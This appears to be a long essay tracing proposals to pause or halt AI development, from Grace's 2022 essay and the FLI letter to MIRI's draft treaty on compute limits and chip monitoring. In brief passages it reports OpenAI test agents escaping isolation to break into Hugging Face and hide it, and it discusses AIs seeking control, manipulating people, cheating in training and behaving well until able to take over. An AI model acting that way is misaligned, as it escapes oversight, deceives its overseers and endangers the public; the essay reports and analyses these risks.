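In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had asked why the idea was so unpopular. In her caricature of the field's history, people spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, then gave up. When others suggested not building the dangerous machine, they replied that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. She thought this was a double standard, because people worked harder when alignment research proved difficult but dropped the subject when coordination did.

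Grace's colleagues had given her many reasons. Besides the familiar worries about reckless rivals and ignorant regulators, they thought the public would never understand the argument. Many safety researchers also had friends at AI companies and thought campaigning against their work would betray them. Grace replied that the companies' researchers presumably didn't want to destroy the world either, and had no right to endanger it.

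She suspected that people also had other motives for not proposing a halt. Some loved what technology had done for humanity and found it painful to side with the Luddites, even superficially. Others hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, or found the project of creating a mind too interesting to oppose.

Grace argued that it needn't be. She compared leaving a probably lethal AGI out of a technological utopia to leaving out radioactive toothpaste, and thought that narrower AI could still help with medicine and ageing. She also noted that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. That example shows that restraint is possible, but also that it can lead to many deaths when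 the fear behind it is excessive. Grace only tentatively favoured slowing AI down, and her main point was that people should think about it.

### The request for six months

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but became public about a week later, on the day Yudkowsky's article appeared. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not stop quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use and improvement of existing systems could continue.

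The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the heads of several AI organisations, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. Some signatories were building AI themselves, including Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had helped create a popular image generator, and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI laboratory Conjecture (Kahn, 2023). The institute now counts 31,810 signatures. Pranksters added some false names at first because the text had leaked before the institute was ready to check signatures.

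During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit compliance. Developers would meanwhile help policymakers create specialised regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research.

Six months was far too short for this work. Within days, the institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the work would "undoubtedly take longer", and said it hoped the pause would help build the political will for it. The letter also stated a more demanding principle, that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. Anyone who applied that principle strictly would want a halt rather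 than a pause, but people could sign the letter without agreeing on what should happen after the six months.

The letter ended hopefully, presenting the pause as a way to enjoy AI safely. It said that "humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI" and described a "long AI summer" in which people would benefit from the systems they already had while society adapted. The phrase was a play on "AI winter", the field's name for periods when funding and interest collapsed. The letter cited limits on human cloning and on altering inherited genes as evidence that societies had stopped dangerous work before.

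### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky refused to sign. In his *TIME* article, he wrote that he respected those who had and that six months would be better than nothing, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Getting from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4 had taken more than sixty years, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. He was therefore thinking of a delay of about thirty years, sixty times as long as the letter's.

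He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. They would also limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit as algorithms improved. If the computation needed to build a given system halved every year, the limit would have to fall to a thirty-second of its original level after five years to keep that system out of reach.

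These rules would also have to bind countries that had not agreed to them. Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers took him to be recommending nuclear strikes. In notes he added over the next two days, he explained that he opposed using nuclear weapons first, and meant that a country's threat of nuclear retaliation should not protect its data centre from a conventional attack. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent, though he accepted that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten countries outside a treaty in this way.

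He also distinguished force that states use under a law or treaty from violence by individuals, which he did not endorse. He argued that every law ultimately relies on force and that people who propose one should be honest about that. This is a fair defence of his candour, but it doesn't show that the policy is worth the risk. If training runs will otherwise kill everyone, a small chance of nuclear war is the lesser danger. But some readers who shared his fear of AI and put the risk of extinction below 20 per cent thought bombing Chinese data centres was insane.

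If he could write the laws however he liked, Yudkowsky might make one exception to the ban, for AIs trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that developers did not train them on text from the internet or to the point where they began to talk or plan. He would drop even this exception if it complicated the ban. He proposed no restrictions on other technologies, apart from the chips that AI depends on. He also wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves.

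His view of enforcement had changed more. In 2000 he had planned to quietly rent a supercomputer and move his project abroad if America banned it, and the terms he now proposed would have prevented him from doing either.

He still lacked confidence in governments. In 2022 he had told people who hoped to solve the problem through policy to first try banning gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous). He now took some hope from ordinary people, because friends had told him that outsiders who heard about the risk of extinction often replied, "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. But he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal, and wrote that he had spent those twenty years trying to create other options. He later said of policy, "There is just nothing else left." MIRI made a halt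 its formal aim the following January.

### Objections to stopping

Critics often complained that nobody could verify a pause. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter called for a "verifiable" moratorium without explaining how verification would work. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute suggested limiting the amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers considered a good predictor of the resulting system's power. Few companies could afford runs that large, so few would need to be watched. But somebody would still need the authority to inspect their data centres, and a company with better algorithms could build a more powerful system without exceeding the limit. Yudkowsky's proposal to track chips and lower the limit over time would deal with these problems better, but would require much more intrusive controls.

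Others feared that a pause would create an "overhang", a surplus of computing power that developers would use all at once when the pause ended. Suppose developers normally double the computation in their largest training runs every six months. If they miss one round but keep buying chips, their next system could use four times as much computation as the last, and nobody would have studied a system in between. If Christiano is right that people can learn how to align dangerous systems from slightly weaker ones, they would lose a chance to learn by skipping that system.

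The size of the surplus would depend on what else is restricted. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and governments could lift the restrictions gradually. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down the large clusters, so his plan would leave little hardware available, though researchers might still discover better algorithms. The objection is stronger against the letter's proposal, since six months is probably too short to discourage anyone from buying chips.

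A related worry was that safety research might work best on systems close to the dangerous ones, so it would be better to continue development now and slow down later. Grace thought this was plausible but unsettled. MIRI's experience gives the argument some support, since MIRI's theoretical work had little to do with the systems companies went on to build. But during a pause, researchers would still have had GPT-4, which nobody understood, and more time to study it.

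The most persistent objection was that a pause would let rivals catch up. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a machine that can't be controlled. The point about length doesn't apply to an indefinite halt, which is one reason Yudkowsky insisted that his be worldwide.

Grace examined this second argument with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build AI, which costs 1 unit. If either builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything they have, worth 10 units each. If they survive and only one has built it, the builder takes the other's 10 units. One player's average results are as follows.

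| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **Player refrains** | −10 | 0 |

Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. If each expects the other to refrain, neither has a reason to build, whereas in the usual arms race building is better whatever the other does.

With Grace's numbers, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent and never build if it is above 90 per cent. In between, the right choice depends on what the rival does. Grace reported that the typical AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent, which would seem to favour racing. But her game treats extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the lower threshold falls from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent, so even people with fairly ordinary risk estimates could have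 good reason to refrain if their rivals do.

The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent, because in this game a second builder adds no danger once a rival is building. Anyone less pessimistic than that should still race against a rival who is certain to build. The case for stopping therefore depends heavily on whether each side can verify that the other has stopped.

Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers. In a more complicated model, each player divided its effort between safety and speed, and half of its safety work benefited the rival. For some plausible values, a careful player did best by putting all its effort into safety, even though this guaranteed that a reckless rival would finish first. She concluded that it was far from obvious whether people in such a race should speed up or slow down.

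### What followed

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Mollman (2023) reported that week, in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) in September that companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected them to stop. Others at his institute had doubts from the beginning. In the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, Akhil (2023) recalled the scientists who had unsuccessfully petitioned the American government in 1945 not to use the atomic bomb on Japan, and asked readers how likely AI companies were to pause under commercial pressure.

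The letter did better at changing public debate. In *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Axios judged that the letter's organisers had lost the battle over the pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Yudkowsky's much more extreme article came up at a White House press briefing. In May, the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a campaign group that organises protests and lobbies for an international treaty against building the most powerful systems.

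Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Critics could reasonably suspect him of wanting his competitors to stop while he caught up. Or he may have preferred that everyone stop and decided to compete when they didn't, much as he and Altman had done in 2015. Either way, his signature didn't commit him to anything, because the letter asked for a pause that included "all key actors" and the others had not paused.

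On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, signed this statement too, as did Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed.

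None of these three had signed the March letter. They most likely signed the new statement because it did not ask them to stop anything. Its organisers had kept it short so that people who disagreed about what to do could still sign it. Both supporters of a halt and heads of companies racing to build AI could endorse it.

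## Hinton, Bengio and other builders who turned to warning

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent most of their careers making AI more capable, and neither belonged to Yudkowsky's circle. They and several other people who built or funded modern AI now want limits on it. Most of them ask for less than a halt, though many readers think they are all calling for one.

### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton worked on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. In 1986 he proposed a way to predict the next word in a sequence. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* describes this as the foundation of today's language models. In 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google from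 2013 until May 2023. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, quotes him as saying he couldn't discuss AI safety freely while Google was paying him.

*"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (Allyn, 2023) reports that Hinton was unsettled when a Google chatbot seemed to understand a joke he told it. He was also unsettled to realise that AI might surpass people in perhaps five years, instead of the 30 to 50 he had expected.

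Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but he now thought they had an advantage that no brain could match. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model are each trained on a different set of books. Because the copies all have the same connections, a computer can combine the changes training makes in each one, giving every copy what any of them learned. A person who knows quantum mechanics has to teach it to others slowly, in words. Hinton also pointed out, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that language models hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain.

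This explains how machines could become more intelligent than people, but not why they would harm anyone. To explain the harm, Hinton argued that someone would eventually let AIs choose their own subgoals, and that an AI would soon find that having more control helps with almost any goal. If it had read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote", it could get people to do things it couldn't do itself.

Hinton told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work. Two days later he said he had no real regrets, because until recently he had thought the danger was far off. AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* reports that he was keeping his investment in Cohere, an AI company, because language models had many good uses in medicine and elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out of its AI ethics team, complained that he had not used his ten years of influence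 there to speak out about the harm AI was already doing.

### What Hinton asks for

Hinton refused to sign the March 2023 pause letter. He thought that if Americans stopped their research, it would happen in China instead, because the productivity gains were so large. That May he said it might be rational to stop developing AI, but naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing. He had no policy to propose. His one hopeful thought was that rivals should be able to cooperate to prevent a machine takeover, because it would be bad for everyone. Advocates of a worldwide halt also apply this argument to AI research itself.

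Hinton's estimates of the danger have become more specific. Asked in March 2023 whether AI could wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By the end of 2024 he put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, and *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave the same figure in June 2026. In November, he endorsed other researchers' estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. The percentages are similar, but the period is much shorter. If the earlier risk were spread evenly over thirty years, only about 3 to 7 per cent would fall in the first ten.

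Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, objected that the 10 to 20 per cent figure had no basis in science or research. Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, according to the Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika. This is a good reason to take such a risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk is that high, and Hinton admits nobody knows its exact size. The comparison also supports a stronger policy than his own, because a sensible passenger would refuse to board, and Hinton doesn't think humanity can stop developing AI.

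On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke to members of Congress at a closed briefing hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. His public statements come mostly from his remarks to reporters. He said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to create safeguards. AI had begun to design better AI, he said, and "We need to slow down" (NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026)). Almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican, Senator John Kennedy, said that even a 1 per cent chance of disaster deserved serious attention but that Congress wasn't ready to seek a global solution. According to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), two "kill switch" bills then before Congress were the legislators' own proposals. One would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the government order them to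 do so.

Hinton's most specific proposal is to regulate AI like medicine. Before releasing a model, a company would have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that it does more good than harm. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him comparing the present approach to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects after companies had put it on sale. According to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), he also supports an international plan, backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries, for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and common standards.

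Requiring approval only before release would miss some of what worries Hinton. It would not have prevented an attack that summer in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Hinton called this a "little Chernobyl" in September. By November he was comparing it to the milder accident at Three Mile Island and predicting a Chernobyl-scale event that year or the next, such as an attack that paralysed the financial system for a week.

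He also wants companies to put more effort into making AIs that care about people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that language models aren't beings, only "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings say. But an AI that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous whether or not it has an inner life.

Hinton supports pacing, approval before release and a prohibition of superintelligence. He once came closer to a conditional halt, telling CNN it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" before people knew how to live alongside them. But in a podcast on 6 October 2026, he again said that AI development would not stop and that AI was too valuable to science, medicine and education to refuse, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

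### Bengio's machine without goals

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He signed the pause letter that Hinton refused to sign. In May 2023 he told AP that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but more optimistic. At the time, he worried most that people would use chatbots to spread disinformation, carry out cyberattacks and destabilise democracies.

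Yoshua Bengio described his change of mind in an August 2023 essay on his website. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years, but he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. He also suspected that researchers avoid such arguments because they want to feel good about their work. ChatGPT persuaded him that there might be much less time, and he began to worry about what would happen to his children and grandchild.

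In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. AI companies are mostly trying to build agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio thinks the danger comes from combining great intelligence with goals and the power to act on them, so he wants Scientist AI to have the intelligence without the goals or the power to act.

One component of Scientist AI would propose theories to explain the available data and give each a probability. Another would answer questions by averaging over all the theories. The system would treat a written claim as evidence that someone made it, not as fact, and it would have no stake in how anyone used its answers. Bengio hopes it could help scientists with research and also check the actions of less trustworthy agents.

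Suppose an agent wants to change the software that controls a power grid. Scientist AI gives a 70 per cent probability to a theory on which the change has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a blackout, and 30 per cent to a theory on which the chance is 20 per cent. The overall risk is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 per cent. If the operators accept at most 1 per cent, they block the change. A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would have reported a risk of 0.1 per cent and let it through.

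The design has two obvious weaknesses. Someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Companies that profit from agents also have little reason to replace them with a system that only answers questions. Even if LawZero's design works, laws might still be needed to make others use it.

Bengio is still a builder. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he hopes that a better design can make very powerful AI safe, though he wants a machine without goals rather than one with good goals. MIRI's proposed treaty would limit training computation regardless of the design, so it would also forbid training his Scientist AI on the scale of today's largest systems.

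### Leahy and Tallinn

Of the people in this section, Connor Leahy is the closest to wanting a halt. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built language models similar to OpenAI's and let anyone download them. They argued that companies would build such models anyway, and that safety researchers outside the companies needed some to study. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture to work on alignment. He came to believe that companies were racing to build systems nobody could control, faster than research could make them safe. By late 2023 he was campaigning for a legal cap on the computing power used to train AI models.

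Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was already worried when he invested in AI. He read Yudkowsky's writing in 2009, then became an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. He has said he invested partly to stay close to the companies and talk to them about safety. He signed the pause letter and has favoured a global off switch and limits on training runs.

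The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable fund associated with Tallinn, also supports groups that want AI regulation. In 2025 it recommended more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project and $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, according to the conservative newsletter Amuse on X. The newsletter opposes such regulation and argues that these groups are not independent, because strict rules could protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. It acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing what the groups say. His investments are a conflict of interest worth disclosing, but they don't explain his support for limits on training runs, which would restrict Anthropic too.

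### The paper on an intelligence explosion

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, Hinton, Bengio and twenty others warn that AI systems taking over AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

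The process they fear resembles the one Yudkowsky planned to start with his seed AI. Whether it speeds up or fades depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is how many times the automated workforce doubles each time the total research done doubles.

Each new doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the last, so progress accelerates only if the workforce more than doubles in the meantime, which happens when *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.5, the workforce grows about 2.8-fold, and the next doubling takes about 30 per cent less time. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes about 40 per cent longer.

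The paper cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster than today within about eighteen months. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, the available evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more.

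They want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is progressing. Auditors might work inside the companies. They also want governments to consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and to prepare ways to verify agreements on pacing and to pause particular research workloads.

The paper does not call for a halt to frontier training or a ban on superintelligence. It warns that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except its favourite, and it counts delayed benefits as a drawback, including medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing, which Yudkowsky had once expected to destroy the world. Hinton and Bengio have both supported a ban on superintelligence elsewhere, while Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they may well disagree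 about going further.

### Surprised by success

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because AI systems became capable much sooner than they had expected. MIRI's leaders had expected powerful AI all along, and they lost hope when their attempts to make it safe failed. If AI progress stalled for twenty years, Hinton and Bengio would have good reason to relax, while MIRI would welcome the time but still think the problem of making AI safe was unsolved.

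This difference helps explain why Hinton's estimate of the danger is so much lower than MIRI's 90 per cent or more. He saw that machines might become more intelligent than people, but he had not spent years failing to align them. He still thinks people can avert the danger with strict rules and AIs that don't want to harm anyone. MIRI thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Hinton is less certain that AI was worth inventing. He told the *Guardian* that it could bring a wonderful future, but also that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it".

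LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw the same progress but was not alarmed. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that he took no part in the September paper. He argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well enough, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He expects that to require a different kind of AI, which he is trying to build. He also thinks people want to dominate others because they evolved as social animals, and that machines will have no such desire unless someone gives it to them. He believes engineers can build goals and limits into AI and improve them gradually, as they did with jet engine safety.

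If LeCun is right about language models, there may be more time than Hinton thinks, but the AI LeCun wants to build could still be dangerous. Hinton's argument about subgoals applies even to a machine that doesn't enjoy power, as long as power is useful for its other goals. LeCun answers that engineers will give machines goals that rule out seeking power, but MIRI spent years trying to learn how to do that and failed.

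## MIRI's programme for a worldwide halt, 2024–2026

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy first, communication second and research third. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous October, wrote that MIRI would try to get the world's major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its communications work would mainly support this aim, and it would also keep doing research.

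### Why MIRI turned to governments

MIRI had admitted in 2020 that its main research programme had failed, and Bourgon now thought alignment researchers in general were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In MIRI's view, most of them were working on side issues or assuming the hard parts away. In a poll of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, so the field might have only about a decade unless governments gave it more time.

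Meanwhile, Bourgon's hopes for diplomacy had risen a little. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the public and politicians took talk of extinction much more seriously than MIRI would have predicted at the start of 2023. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Senators and their staff took notes.

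Asking for a number doesn't commit a senator to anything. Harlan Stewart, a new member of MIRI's communications team, wrote in a newsletter that MIRI had become more hopeful about an agreement only "relatively speaking" (Stewart). Bourgon thought that if governments weren't ready to stop, MIRI could at least prepare laws and precedents for them to use after a serious AI disaster that humanity survived.

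One colleague disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. The colleague accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and argued that officials and AI companies had a greater need for rigorous technical arguments, for example about how to write safety standards that measure the right things.

The new programme cost about as much as the old one. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, the institute expected to spend $5.6 million that year, near the low end of its annual spending over the previous five years.

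In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy that stated its objective as "Shut it Down" (MIRI, 2024). MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide, and asked governments and laboratories to build an off switch in the meantime. MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, worried that legislators would bargain over a halt as they do over any other bill, and weaken it until it no longer worked. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

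People had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She replied that plenty of organisations were already trying that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. MIRI would be blunt, even if some politicians stopped inviting it. It would not organise protests. Nor would it build demonstrations of frightening AI, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities MIRI feared most, it would be too late. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who was already overstretched.

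### The book and its critics

Duleba's plans included a short book for general readers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), MIRI published discussion questions and offered to help reading groups. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. This leaves open the possibility that people with much better methods could survive.

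Soares explains the reasoning in "Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes" (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine *Exame*. He says developers train AIs on hundreds of millions of difficult problems, and the AIs pick up whatever tendencies help solve them, including cheating and hoarding resources. A far more capable AI with such tendencies would compete with people for resources and win. He thinks today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He compares the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans, which make the laboratory safer but don't make the potion of immortality work.

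That September, MIRI (2025) also rejected an idea close to its 2017 strategy of relying on one careful project. MIRI wrote that even if governments banned all other frontier development and put a single project under tight international control, "by far the likeliest outcome" would be that everyone dies. Without competitors, the project would have more time, but its researchers still wouldn't know how to align what they built.

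Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, welcomed the book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom in their review, "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". They wrote that, given the book's title, a reader would expect it to be full of evidence.

The charge of unfalsifiability has some merit, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous AI to behave well while it is weak. Suppose one theory is that current AIs are safe, another is that they are waiting for their chance, and good behaviour today is 95 per cent likely under both. Observing good behaviour then does not change the relative odds of the two theories. It is evidence of neither safety nor danger, so the case for danger has to rest on other grounds.

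Other parts of the argument can be tested. The book's thesis would be much weaker if researchers learned to read an AI's goals directly and found that training reliably produced the intended ones. Nobody can safely test what an AI would do once it could overpower humanity, but this is also a problem for anyone who predicts that it would behave well.

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists this review in its guide *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, alongside responses by the philosophers William MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's title question is how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be. This matters because an AI could have very strange motives without wanting to take over, for example if it cared about something odd but cared even more about not breaking rules. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can reliably produce even this weaker kind of safety. People who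 think many kinds of motive would be safe enough will worry much less about a training process that produces strange ones.

Kraus (2025) criticised the book's case as unsettled in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. This is a good reason to doubt the certainty of the book's title, but uncertainty about extinction is also a reason for caution.

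Soares says he doesn't mean the title as a certainty. He told Exame to read it as a warning, like saying that we will die if our bus goes over a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but the sensible thing is to stop before arguing about the exact odds. The comparison works best if stopping requires little sacrifice, because the odds matter more as the sacrifice grows. A driver only has to brake, whereas a worldwide halt would require governments to monitor most of the world's AI chips and give up benefits that might save lives.

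MIRI's governance team therefore argued from a lower estimate. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They add that people who don't worry about misalignment might still support a halt, because it would reduce the risks of mass unemployment and of war between states competing for the most powerful AI.

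### How the ban would work

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement two months after the book. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and suggest working up to it in stages, starting with measures to make AI projects more open and build trust between countries. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Each could veto any decision. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits.

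The coalition needs both the United States and China because neither can achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two stopped together without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

#### Limits on training

They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. They would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it.

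| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | Equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | The owner must keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

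The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the agreement would allow. The agreement would set a separate limit for older models because companies have already released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those models, but they can try to stop people from making them much more powerful.

To see what the limits mean in practice, take the H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI. Running at half its top speed on 8-bit numbers, it performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so sixteen chips perform

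16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a day.

| Cluster | Running time | Total FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 9.6 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |
| 16 H100s | 30 days | 4.1 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 1,000 H100s | 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The thousand chips would break the ban on the twelfth day. The sixteen would cross the lower limit after 7.3 days but take two years to reach the upper one. Someone with sixteen undeclared chips could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would struggle to train anything the agreement forbids outright. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because small groups of chips are so hard to find.

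A developer who wanted to train a model between the two main limits would first have to show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. They would check that it used only methods from an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

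#### Finding and watching the chips

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register anything. Owners of larger groups of chips would have 120 days to move them into declared facilities. Each country would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

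Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but the researchers are unsure about one with 1,000. To find smaller clusters of chips, governments would need sales records, interviews and tips from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print them. If inspectors couldn't monitor a chip factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

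Besides locating chips, inspectors would have to check whether they were running an existing model, which the agreement allows, or training a new one. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, which would make large-scale training harder. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips with built-in monitoring might eventually make much of this unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

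#### Restricting research

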